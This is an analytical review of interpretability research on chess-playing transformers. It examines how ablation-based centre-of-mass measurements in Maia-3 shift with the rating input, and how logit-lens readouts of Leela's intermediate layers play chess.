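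Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads. They first calculate a head's direct effect (DE), the amount that its output adds to the correct word's logit without any help from later layers. Then they ablate the head and compare the actual change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta\text{DE}$$

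In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Removing it should lower the correct word's logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this for each head of Pythia-1B, a language model, over a million tokens of text, and then repeated the measurement on other models. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was almost never complete and varied a lot from token to token. In some cases the later components overcompensated, so that the correct word had a higher logit without the head.

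Part of the repair comes from normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and no later layer responds, then

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

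For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 if the word's logit is 10, and −0.41 if it is 5. The head's direct effect is the same in both cases, but its mass is smaller when the logit is higher. This could matter in a rating sweep if the fork's logit rises with the rating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough indication. Zero ablation distorts the scale most. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation.

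Rushing and Nanda think imperfect repair is tolerable when the aim is to list the important heads, since an important head usually still stands out when its measured effect is only 30 per cent of its true effect. Repair distorts the centre of mass more easily, because the centre depends on the size of every effect. In the table above, layer 2's effect drops from 0.6 to 0.12 at the higher rating. The same drop would occur if layer 2 worked as before but later layers replaced 80 per cent of its contribution. The centre would then rise by one and a half layers because the network had become better at compensating for a missing head.

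Nobody appears to have measured self-repair in Maia-3, and the calculation would need some adapting. In a language model, the logit is roughly the sum of the components' direct effects. Maia-3 instead multiplies a vector from the knight's square by a vector from its destination, so if a head writes to both squares, the effect of each contribution depends on the other.

### Is one logit meaningful alone?

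Litman measures only the target move's logit, arguing that it has meaning independent of the alternative moves. It is true that raising another move's logit doesn't alter it. But the level of a logit means nothing until there is another logit to compare it with. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

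Maia-3 learned to predict moves through these probabilities, so its training did not determine the zero point of the logits. A head that adds 1 to every logit does not affect play, but it has a mass of 1 when measured by ablation.

In the earlier three-move example, the fork has a logit of 5 and a probability of 70 per cent, and the alternatives have logits of 4 and 2. The table compares the effects of removing each of three heads.

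| What removing the head does | Change in the fork's logit | Change in its lead over the 4 | New probability of the fork |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowers all three logits by 1 | −1 | 0 | 70% |
| Lowers only the fork's logit by 1 | −1 | −1 | 47% |
| Raises the best alternative's logit by 1 | 0 | −1 | 49% |

Litman's measure can't distinguish the head that changes nothing about the network's play from the one that takes away a third of the fork's probability. It also gives no mass to a head that helps the fork by suppressing its main rival. Whether to count that head depends on the question being asked, because it plays no part in scoring the fork but does affect whether the network plays it.

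Zhang and Nanda, whom Litman cites for another choice, recommend the logit difference for this reason. In their example, a head raises the logits of all names, so measuring only the correct name's logit would wrongly suggest that the head helps choose between two names. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same advice. Heimersheim and Nanda, however, find that using a single logit tends to work in practice, though they consider it somewhat unprincipled because its baseline is arbitrary. Centring the logits so that they average zero can help, and Rushing and Nanda did so throughout their study.

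There is some evidence that a single move's logit is a usable measure in Maia-3 too. In Litman's work on the smallest version, removing L5H5 lowered the logit of knight forks by 2.94 on average, while removing any of the other heads he tested in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. Removing L5H5 also stopped the fork from being the top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head tested. A shift that affects all moves equally can't change which move is on top, so most of this effect must be real. A common shift remains possible for the other heads and for the 23-million-parameter version used in the rating sweep.

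A head that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on play, but it can still distort a comparison between the fork's centre of mass and another move's. Suppose the fork has a mass of 0.6 and the other move has 0.2, all in layer 2, so both centres are at 2. At a higher rating, a head in layer 7 starts to add 0.5 to every logit. The fork's centre then rises to 4.27 and the other move's to 5.57, so both appear to have moved deeper. To avoid this, the experimenter has to subtract each head's effect on one move's logit from its effect on the other's before calculating any masses.

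A logit difference has drawbacks of its own. The result depends on which alternative the experimenter picks, and the best alternative at 700 may not be the best at 2500, so it should stay the same throughout the sweep. Damage to the network in general can also bring all its logits closer together, which changes the difference without telling anything specific about the fork. The log odds avoid the choice of a single rival. If $p$ is the fork's probability and $z_f$ its logit,

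$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_f - \log\sum_{j\neq f} e^{z_j}$$

A common shift cancels out here as well. Jenner and colleagues used log odds in their experiments on Leela.

Probabilities are a poor measure for this question. If removing a head lowers only the fork's logit, by 1, the fork's probability falls by 23 percentage points when it starts at 50 per cent but by only about 3 when it starts at 98 per cent. Raising the rating also changes the fork's probability, so a head's mass could shrink just because the fork had become more probable. Measuring probabilities can also hide heads that lower an answer's logit. Zhang and Nanda looked for two such heads in GPT-2 small by restoring each of them after disrupting the input. The disruption had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They found both heads when they measured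 the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

Checking the existing result against these alternatives would take little compute. Every ablated pass already produces all 4,352 logits, so one run can provide the lone logit, the difference, the log odds and the centred logit. Centring should probably use only the legal moves, because an average over all 4,352 logits would mostly reflect illegal ones.

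### Support and suppression

Taking absolute values keeps the centre of mass within the model's range of layers. With signed values, a layer 2 head that raises the fork's logit by 1 and a layer 7 head that lowers it by 0.8 would give (2 × 1 − 7 × 0.8)/0.2 = −18. However, absolute values count support for a move and suppression of it equally.

Litman's earlier work shows why the sign of the logit change is useful. Removing L5H5 in the smallest Maia-3 lowered the logit of knight forks so sharply that he first took the head for a fork detector. Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) then tested other moves. For pawn forks, removing the head changed the logit by only +0.10 on average. For weak knight moves that attack nothing, it raised the logit by 0.78, so the head normally lowers it. For weak knight moves that do attack something, the rise was 0.27. He concluded that the head grades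 knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones. Absolute values for knight forks alone would not have ruled out the first interpretation.

In a rating sweep, late mass could therefore rise because late heads support the fork or because they lower its logit. Both would move the centre towards the output. Calculating one centre for the heads that support the move and another for those that suppress it would distinguish these cases.

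Absolute values also never cancel, so small effects add up. Suppose one head in layer 2 has a mass of 0.6 and each of the other 127 heads has a mass of 0.01. The small masses sum to 1.27, more than twice the mass of the layer 2 head, and move the centre from 2 to 3.03. Small effects spread evenly over the layers always move the centre towards 3.5, the middle of the stack.

### Heads, MLPs and whole layers

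Litman's sweep removes attention heads but not MLPs, so it shows which layers move information between squares but not where the MLPs do their computation. If heads in layer 3 gathered the information that MLPs in later layers need to recognise the fork, the centre of mass would be 3. It would still be 3 if the stronger setting relied more on the MLPs in layers 6 and 7.

Removing a whole layer tests both its attention heads and its feed-forward network, and prevents redundant heads within that layer from compensating for each other. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skip whole layers of language models and use the effects to calculate a depth score, also a weighted average of layer numbers. But skipping a layer does more damage than removing one head, and it can't show which head was responsible.

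The effects of single layers don't simply add up either. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and compared each group's joint effect with the sum of its layers' separate effects. The highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum, respectively. They suggest that several layers may do something together that none does alone, and recommend starting with single layers.

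Some components also matter for every task. In GPT-2, the first MLP has a large influence on the output for any prompt. An early-layer head in Maia-3 that tracks where the pieces are would have a large mass for forks, quiet moves and blunders. This makes the absolute depth of the centre hard to interpret. A change in the centre between two ratings is somewhat easier to interpret, as long as the chess positions and moves stay the same. Adding the eight MLPs to the sweep would take 8 × 19 × 500 = 76,000 more passes per piece type, about 6 per cent of the passes already needed for the heads.

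## What changed inside Maia-3 as its rating input rose

In Litman's sweep of 500 royal forks per piece, the centre of mass moved towards the output for pawn, bishop, knight and rook forks as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. His main figures come from the positions where the fork is the network's most likely move at all 19 ratings.

The table below sums his 100-point steps into four ranges. Shifts are in layers, and the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

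| Fork by | Positions | 700–1100 | 1100–1500 | 1500–2000 | 2000–2500 | Whole shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.519 ± 0.040 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.258 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.547 ± 0.040 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.498 | 0.166 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.880 ± 0.028 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.290 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.522 ± 0.041 |

The knight's centre moves by almost one layer in a stack of eight, and the others move by about half a layer. The early layers still matter a lot at high ratings. In a plot for rook forks, which probably covers all 500 positions, the centre moves from 3.13 at a rating of 700 to 3.63 at 2500, so it stays near the middle of the stack.

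### Most of the shift happens at low ratings

Each 100-point step changes the rating vector by the same amount, but the effect on the centre shrinks quickly as the rating rises. The knight's centre moves by 0.169 layers from 700 to 800 but by only 0.013 from 2400 to 2500. About 57 per cent of the knight's total shift occurs between 700 and 1100, compared with 69 per cent for the pawn, 56 per cent for the rook and 47 per cent for the bishop. The pawn's shift in the last step is +0.002 ± 0.003 layers, which is consistent with no movement.

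The size of the shift therefore doesn't follow playing strength in any simple way. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 should score about 91 per cent against one rated 700, as should a player rated 2500 against one rated 2100. Raising the rating input from 700 to 1100 moves the knight's centre by 0.498 layers, but raising it from 2100 to 2500 moves it by only 0.073. The comparison would look different if Maia-3's real strength rises less evenly than its rating input. On these figures, the result mostly reflects the difference between near-beginners and casual players.

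The bishop is a partial exception. The steps by which its centre moves shrink to 0.015 layers between ratings of 1500 and 1700, then grow to 0.026 between 2100 and 2300. The error margins of 0.003 to 0.004 are too small to explain this difference. The centre seems to move in two phases, the second at the level of strong amateurs.

Some of the early rise could also come from many small effects pulling the centre towards 3.5, since the total causal mass grows with the rating. The rook's centre reaches 3.51 at a rating of 1500, so this pull could account for up to three quarters of its rise, but not the last quarter, which takes the centre past 3.5.

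### The sample behind each figure

The paper reports three values for the knight's shift, each from a different sample. The shift is 0.880 in the 368 positions where the fork is always the top move, 0.864 in the 392 positions that Litman used for the edited boards described below, and 0.850 in all 500 positions.

The small difference between the first and last figures is informative. If the 368 positions are part of the 500 and both figures are plain averages over positions, the other 132 must have shifted by about

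$$\frac{500 \times 0.850 - 368 \times 0.880}{132} \approx 0.77 \text{ layers}$$

The rating can change whether the fork is the network's first choice only in these 132 positions. If later layers allow a stronger player to find the fork, the shift should arguably be largest in these positions, but it is slightly smaller. This evidence is weak because the 132 may include forks that the network doesn't prefer at any rating. A better test would use only the positions where the fork becomes the first choice partway through the sweep, and check whether the centre moves faster around the rating where that happens.

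The forks are probably fairly easy. In *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026), his first post on Maia-3, Litman noted that he took his positions from games in which someone played the fork, which may leave out forks that are hard to find. The move in his main example was also checkmate, so the fork was not the only reason for the network to favor it. He has since refined his rules for collecting positions but still lists them as a limitation, because every later figure depends on them.

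### Moves that aren't forks

To check whether the layers would shift the same way for any move, Litman also followed three other kinds of move on the same boards. The best alternative is the most probable move that isn't the fork. A quiet move, such as moving the white king from g1 to f2 in the running example, creates no new attack, gives no check, captures nothing and leaves the moved piece safe. A blunder, such as pushing White's pawn to e4, leaves a piece where the opponent can take it for nothing. He chose each move once, at a rating of 1500, and then measured it at all 19 ratings.

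All of the moves, including the quiet ones, shifted to later layers. The table compares the fork, in the positions where it is always the top move, with the other two.

| Boards with a fork by | Fork | Best alternative | Blunder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pawn | 0.519 ± 0.040 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.209 ± 0.031 |
| Bishop | 0.547 ± 0.040 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.249 ± 0.030 |
| Knight | 0.880 ± 0.028 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.318 ± 0.030 |
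| Rook | 0.522 ± 0.041 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.218 ± 0.029 |

Between a third and a half of the fork's shift therefore also occurs for moves unrelated to the fork. The remaining shift is about 0.3 layers for the pawn, bishop and rook and about 0.6 for the knight. Blunders on the knight boards also shift more than blunders on the pawn boards, possibly because more of them are knight moves.

Litman argues that the centre doesn't only reflect confidence. A higher rating setting gives good moves higher probabilities, so their centres might move later just because the network is surer of them. But alternatives and blunders become less likely as the rating rises, and their centres also move later. The best alternative's probability falls from 0.13 to 0.15 at 700, depending on the piece, to 0.06 to 0.09 at 2500. If the centre followed a move's own probability, the best alternative's centre should have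 moved earlier or stayed put.

That reply answers the objection as he states it, but not a slightly different version. Suppose that at higher ratings the late layers sharpen the whole policy, raising good moves and lowering bad ones. Take a blunder whose logit depends on two heads. At a rating of 700, a head in layer 2 raises the logit by 0.6 and a head in layer 7 lowers it by 0.1. At 2500, the layer 2 head has the same effect, but the layer 7 head lowers the logit by 0.6. The blunder is now less likely, and its centre has moved from 2.71 to 4.5 because causal mass ignores the sign. Sharpening of this kind would therefore produce both a lower probability and a later centre. Computing separate centres for supporting and suppressing heads would settle the matter, and the sweep already contains the signed values needed.

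His other defence is that, in a measurement without ablation, the fork's logit also approaches its final value later in the network as the rating rises.

### Taking the fork apart

To find out which part of a fork matters, Litman edited the boards but kept the move the same. In the running example, one version keeps the knight's check but removes its attack on the queen. Another moves the black king to the nearest safe square, so that the knight attacks only the queen. In a third, the knight attacks two pieces, neither of them a king or queen. Every edited board had to be legal and leave the opponent unable to capture the piece that moved.

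| Piece | Positions | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Attack on two lesser pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bishop | 385 | 0.533 ± 0.034 | 0.284 ± 0.032 | 0.183 ± 0.034 | 0.256 ± 0.035 |
| Knight | 392 | 0.864 ± 0.026 | 0.400 ± 0.033 | 0.342 ± 0.036 | 0.558 ± 0.037 |
| Rook | 246 | 0.516 ± 0.040 | 0.343 ± 0.033 | 0.286 ± 0.036 | 0.273 ± 0.037 |

For pawns, the fork shifts by 0.548 layers on these boards. Litman couldn't distinguish this from the shift for a pawn move that only gives check, so the attack on the queen seems to add nothing. For the other three pieces, the full fork clearly shifts more than any of its parts.

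A knight move that attacks two lesser pieces shifts by 0.558 layers, more than a knight check, although it threatens much less. With bishops and rooks, a double attack shifts no more than a check does. So the knight's extra shift may have more to do with attacking two targets at once than with the value of the targets.

Litman notes that the knight fork's shift is larger than the shifts of its two parts combined (0.400 + 0.342 = 0.742), and takes this as consistent with the network treating a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. The bishop fork shows the same pattern less strongly, with a shift of 0.533 against 0.467 for its parts combined. The rook fork's shift is smaller than that of its parts combined, at 0.516 against 0.629.

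These sums are hard to interpret because a centre of mass is a ratio, so its shifts need not add up even when the masses do. Suppose every version of a move has a mass of 1 in layer 2 at a rating of 700. At 2500, giving check adds a mass of 1 in layer 5, and so does attacking the queen. Either one alone moves the centre from layer 2 to layer 3.5, a shift of 1.5. A fork does both, so its centre moves to (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4, a shift of 2, which is less than the 3 you get by adding the separate shifts. The knight's surplus is therefore unusual, but neither a surplus nor a shortfall shows whether the network has a separate representation of forks.

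Adding the figures for the check and the queen attack also counts the shift common to all moves twice. The best alternative on the knight boards shifts by 0.29. Subtracting that from each figure leaves about 0.57 for the fork, 0.11 for the check and 0.05 for the queen attack, so the knight's surplus looks larger than it does in the raw numbers.

There is a more direct way to ask the question. Litman, in *Fork around and find out part 2*, worked with the logits themselves, using the smallest Maia-3 at a rating of 2700. He calculated

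$$I = z_{\text{fork}} - z_{\text{check only}} - z_{\text{queen only}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

which is zero if the check and the queen attack contribute independently. It stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end, so in that model the fork was mostly the sum of its parts. Nobody has reported the same calculation for the larger model across ratings. If $I$ grew with the rating, that would be much better evidence for a specialised fork computation than the shifts are.

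Editing a board also changes how good the move is. In the smallest model, only 172 of 500 knight checks were still the network's top move after the queen was removed. Comparing forks with their parts therefore partly compares moves the network would play with moves it wouldn't.

### Puzzles and the length of the solution

Forks are only one kind of tactic, so Litman ran a simplified sweep, with fewer ratings, on labelled puzzles from Lichess. For each puzzle, he subtracted the shift of the best other move on the board from the shift of the solution's first move, and called the result the excess. For his own knight forks, the excess is 0.850 − 0.337 = 0.513, using all 500 positions. Each puzzle theme has 350 positions.

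| Theme | What the move does | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Royal knight fork | Litman's own set | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate | A knight mates a king boxed in by its own pieces | 0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack | Moves out of the way of another piece's attack | 0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Hanging piece | Takes an undefended piece | 0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
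| Fork | Attacks any two targets with any piece | 0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Discovered check | Moves out of the way of another piece's check | 0.178 | 0.133 to 0.226 |
| Mate in 1 | Gives checkmate | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in 3 | Forces mate on the third move | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Double check | Checks with two pieces | 0.111 | 0.070 to 0.159 |
| Mate in 2 | Forces mate on the second move | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
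| Very long | Starts a long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Skewer | Attacks a piece with another behind it | 0.087 | 0.038 to 0.135 |
| Pin | Ties a piece to the one behind it | 0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | Gives up material | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

Longer solutions do not show a larger excess, although they should if later layers mainly served to look further ahead. A mate in one, which takes a single half-move, has a larger excess than a mate in three, which takes five. The published intervals put the difference (mate in three minus mate in one) at roughly −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage for the longer mate is tiny. Long solutions without mate don't show a larger excess either.

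Litman concludes that the make-up of a move predicts its shift, but puzzle difficulty doesn't. He points out that most of the top themes involve either a knight or two pieces working together. But the third is taking an undefended piece, which is about the simplest tactic in chess.

The moving piece may explain part of this ranking. Only a knight can give a smothered mate, and the other themes will contain different shares of knight moves. Subtracting the best alternatives from the fork shifts in the earlier table gives an excess of about 0.30 for pawn forks, 0.32 for bishop forks and 0.26 for rook forks. The samples differ slightly, but these figures would put the other royal forks close to the smothered mates and discovered attacks, with the knight fork far ahead. Splitting each theme by the piece that moves would show how much of the ranking is due to knight moves.

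The number of moves to mate is also a rough measure of difficulty. Some mates in one are hard to spot, and some mates in three consist of obvious checks. Lichess rates every puzzle's difficulty by how players do on it, and sorting the puzzles by that rating would test the claim better.

### Three attention heads

The later centre could come from late heads having more effect or from early heads having less. Litman's single-head measurements favour the first explanation. At a rating of 700, the forks depend heavily on head L2H8. Removing it lowers the fork's logit by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 for every piece and at every rating. Its share of the total causal mass declines because its effect stays about the same while the total grows.

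On knight forks, the growth comes largely from two attention heads, L5H2 and L7H12. Their effects increase four- to eightfold as the rating input rises from 700 to 2500, and at 2500 they together account for 30 per cent of the total causal mass.

That is enough to explain most of the knight's shift. If the two heads have equal mass, their joint centre is at layer 6. Suppose their mass grows sixfold while all other heads keep a constant mass centred on layer 3. If the total mass is 100 at 2500, the pair has 30 at that rating and 5 at 700, and the other heads have 70 at both. The overall centre then moves from (70 × 3 + 5 × 6)/75 = 3.2 at 700 to (70 × 3 + 30 × 6)/100 = 3.9 at 2500. Two heads out of 128 would therefore produce a shift of 0.7 layers, compared with the 0.88 he measured. The assumptions are crude, especially the constant mass of the other heads, but the knight's apparent use of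 deeper layers may largely reflect greater use of these two heads. There is no comparable account of which heads move the centre for pawns, bishops and rooks.

Litman tentatively explains the three heads by what they attend to at a rating of 2400. From a given square, L2H8 attends to valuable pieces nearby on the diagonals. L5H2 attends to squares a knight's move away, most strongly from a valuable piece's square to one where a knight would fork that piece and another. L7H12 shows a similar but less clear pattern. The early head might therefore supply general information about where the targets are, which the later heads use for computations specific to knights. On this account, the network would rely mostly on the general information at low ratings.

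He drew these patterns from a single position. How well they generalize to other positions depends on which part of the attention produced them. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3's attention across 30,000 positions. For a given square and head, the geometric part correlated at 0.770 between positions and the ordinary comparison part at 0.230. A knight-shaped pattern that comes from the geometric part will therefore probably reappear on other boards. A preference for squares where a fork is possible more likely comes from the comparison part, so one position is weak evidence that it would reappear.

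A head's attention pattern can also be misleading. L5H5 in the smallest Maia-3 had a knight-shaped pattern too, but it turned out not to be a fork detector. *Fork around and find out part 3* also reports a head pattern shaped like a bishop's moves that was unrelated to where bishop moves become readable in the network. L5H2 and L7H12 haven't yet had the tests that changed the interpretation of L5H5, such as measuring their effect on knight moves that attack nothing or only appear to threaten something. The large shift for knights attacking two lesser pieces is a hint that these heads, too, respond to more than royal forks.

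Some of the computation may happen in between, in parts of the network the sweep didn't cover. Monroe and colleagues studied layers 3 and 4 of an earlier copy of Maia-3 by training transcoders, which break an MLP's computation into separate features. Many of these features responded to tactics such as forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. They chose those two layers because computing power was limited and early checks suggested they were the easiest to interpret, so similar features may exist in other layers. It is possible that the MLPs in the middle layers recognise forks and that L5H2 passes on the result. In that case, the rating would mostly change how much the network uses a fork it has already detected.

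### How much the statistics support

The fork shifts don't depend on a few extreme boards. The margin of ±0.028 layers over 368 knight fork positions implies that the shifts at individual positions have a standard deviation of about 0.27 layers. With an average shift of 0.88 layers, nearly every knight fork must have moved later. Pawn fork shifts vary a little more around a smaller average, so perhaps one in seventeen moved earlier.

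Litman also stresses that the centre rose at all 18 steps for all four pieces. These rises show that the curve is smooth and doesn't turn back, but they aren't 18 separate confirmations of the shift. Eighteen rises in a row would occur about once in 262,000 attempts if each step were an independent coin flip, but the steps aren't independent, because they use the same positions and the same network, and neighbouring ratings are neighbouring points on one straight line. Any smooth curve that climbs and then levels off will rise at every step. The four pieces also aren't separate confirmations, because they share L2H8 and the general shift that affects every move.

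To test significance, he shuffled the 19 rating labels within each position 1,000 times and recalculated the shift each time. No shuffle came close to the real result, so p < 0.001 for every piece. Judging by the average knight curve, shuffled data would typically give a shift of about 0.02 layers in either direction, compared with the actual 0.88. The test rejects the hypothesis that the rating carries no information about the centre, but that hypothesis was never very likely, since the rating is an input to the network and changes its moves. Blunders would easily pass the same test. The test can't show that better play causes the shift, or that forks are special.

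His comparisons between moves are more useful for that purpose. He measured the knight fork and the best other move on the same boards, so anything that shifts both moves' centres equally cancels out of the gap between them (0.513 ± 0.033).

The result is also more credible because Litman predicted the opposite before the experiment. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* reports that he expected tactics to appear in earlier layers as the rating rose. His prediction was about when a tactic becomes readable from the residual stream, not about a centre of mass, but a researcher who expected earlier layers is less likely to have picked an analysis that happened to favour later ones.

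### One network so far

All these intervals, such as ±0.028, measure only variation between chess positions, not between networks, because the main experiment used a single network. Training the same design again from a different random start might put the knight computation in different heads, and the shift could be much larger or smaller.

Litman says initial results suggest the finding also holds in the versions with 5 and 79 million parameters, but he gives no figures. Publishing those results would strengthen the evidence, since the three networks were trained separately, but only partly, because all three have eight layers, similar designs and the same kind of training data.

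No independent replication or published critique of the experiment seems to have appeared yet. In the closest independent work, Jiao and colleagues also changed the rating input of a frozen network but didn't measure depth. They found that the information Maia-2 holds about the board barely changes with the rating, which fits well with L2H8 staying constant while later heads grow. The sweep would be hard to repeat on Maia-2 because it has few layers. Maia-2 also puts all players rated below 1100 into a single category, so it can't be set to different points in the range where more than half of the knight's shift took place.

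Litman has released a notebook that recreates his results, along with the library he built for them. The quickest check would be to rerun the notebook on the other two sizes of Maia-3.

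## Reading moves out of intermediate layers

Ablation shows which heads a move's logit depends on, but not which move the network would rank highest if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens shows this by applying the network's output head to an intermediate layer's activations as if they came from the final layer. In the running example, an experimenter can use the vectors on e2 and f4 after layer 3 of Maia-3 to calculate the knight fork's logit at that layer.

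### How the logit lens works

The method comes from work on language models, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give its usual form. Write $x_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$ and $F_m$ for what layer $m$ adds to it. The complete network and the lens then calculate

$$\text{logits} = \text{Head}\Big(\text{Norm}\Big(x_l + \sum_{m>l} F_m\Big)\Big), \qquad \text{logits}_l = \text{Head}\big(\text{Norm}(x_l)\big)$$

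The lens differs from the full model only in setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. The experimenter runs the model on the position once, saves the vectors on all 64 squares after each layer, and passes each set through the final normalization and the policy head. A softmax over the legal moves then gives a policy for every layer. Jenner and colleagues explain that in Leela, too, each move's logit is computed from only two squares.

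Applying the policy head to an intermediate layer often produces sensible moves because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which encourages a common format for information across layers. This isn't guaranteed, since the head was trained only on the last layer's output. In GPT-2, predictions read from successive layers approach the final prediction fairly steadily.

Leela needs a modified lens. In most recent language models, each layer normalizes a copy of the stream before reading it, and the stream itself remains a plain sum. Leela normalizes the stream itself, twice per layer:

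$$x' = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha x + \text{Attention}(x)\big), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha x' + \text{MLP}(x')\big)$$

Here $\alpha = (2 \times 15)^{1/4} \approx 2.34$ for a 15-layer network. Each normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor $\gamma$. Going straight from layer 5 to the policy head would skip 18 of these normalizations.

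*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* introduced a solution. Sandmann and colleagues later expanded the paper and renamed it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and the results below come from that newer version. To read the stream after a given layer, they set the output of every later attention part and MLP to zero but keep the later normalizations. Each remaining step reduces to $\text{Norm}(\alpha x)$. The $\alpha$ cancels because it also multiplies the standard deviation, but the learned factors $\gamma$ remain. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 for one entry at every step and 1 for another. After layer 11, six normalizations are left, so the first entry shrinks to $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent, relative to the second. The policy head learned to read vectors rescaled in this way.

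Sandmann and colleagues also drop the constants that the later normalizations would add. Keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so this choice makes little difference.

### Playing strength after each layer

Every readout assigns a probability to each legal move, so it can play chess. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament among the readouts from the input and the 14 intermediate layers, the full network, and a reference copy of Leela's policy. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings, and every player always chose its most probable move.

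| Readout | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | 351 | |
| After layer 5 | 993 | 642 |
| After layer 11 | 1117 | 124 |
| After layer 12 | 1356 | 239 |
| After layer 13 | 1670 | 314 |
| Full network | 2268 | 598 |

The last three layers add 1,151 of the 1,917 Elo points, about 60 per cent of the gain, and the last layer alone adds 31 per cent. By the Elo formula, the full network should score about 97 per cent against the same network without its last layer. Layers 6 to 11 together add only 124 points.

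The 60 per cent figure depends on how the players choose their moves. In a second tournament, they chose moves at random, weighted by each layer's probabilities. The input readout then had a rating of 46, layer 11 had 876 and the full network had 1367. The two tournaments' ratings are on different scales, so only the gaps within each tournament are meaningful. In the second, the last three layers supply only 37 per cent of the gain, while layers 0 to 5 supply 58 per cent.

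The full network's policy probably explains much of the difference. In one puzzle that it solves, it gives the winning move a probability of 88 per cent and spreads most of the rest over 37 other moves at about 0.3 per cent each. A player that samples its moves from this policy would therefore miss the win about one time in eight. The late layers do much to rank the right move first, but they leave some probability on bad moves.

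On Lichess, where the bots mostly played their top move, the last three layers account for 67 per cent of the gain at rapid, 74 per cent at blitz and 77 per cent at bullet. These ratings are rougher because the bots could play only other bots. Few of those were weak, so the early-layer bots met the same weak opponents repeatedly.

Leela also settles on an order of moves later than language models settle on an order of words. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

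$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four moves make six pairs, so if two rankings agree on five of them, $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On 10,000 positions from games between engines, the median $\tau$ between Leela's intermediate and final rankings starts below zero, stays low until around layer 12, and then rises sharply. In GPT-2 models it rises almost linearly. A negative $\tau$ means that an early readout disagrees with the final ranking on more pairs of moves than it agrees on. The early layers may rank bad moves higher, or the policy head may decode their activations incorrectly.

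### What the policy head can't read

Suppose that layer 4 computes that f4 is a forking square and writes this to a part of the vector that the policy head doesn't use. Layer 13 then copies it to a part that the policy head does use. The lens would not show the fork until layer 13, and the rating table would show the whole improvement at that layer, although it had only copied the result. Ablation would also show layer 4's contribution, because removing the responsible attention head there would lower the fork's logit.

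Sandmann and colleagues think the middle layers build features that the last layers turn into moves, which may explain the flat stretch between layers 6 and 11. They connect the jump at layer 12 with an attention head in that layer. According to Jenner and colleagues, this head supplies the square of the next move with information about a later move.

Language models give clear evidence that the lens can misread early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that it produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input word. They also measured bias by averaging the probability of each word over many texts and comparing the average at each layer with the average at the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs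 of a model with 160 million parameters and a related one with 12 billion differed by only 0.0068 bits. In a chess model, a lens with this sort of bias might, for example, favour queen moves in every position.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_l = \text{Head}\big(\text{Norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues train the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to make the prediction from layer $l$ match the final output as closely as possible, without changing the model. The tuned lens predicted text better than the plain lens in every model family they tested. A similar translation would probably also raise the ratings of Leela's early and middle layers, so the last three layers would account for a smaller share of the gain.

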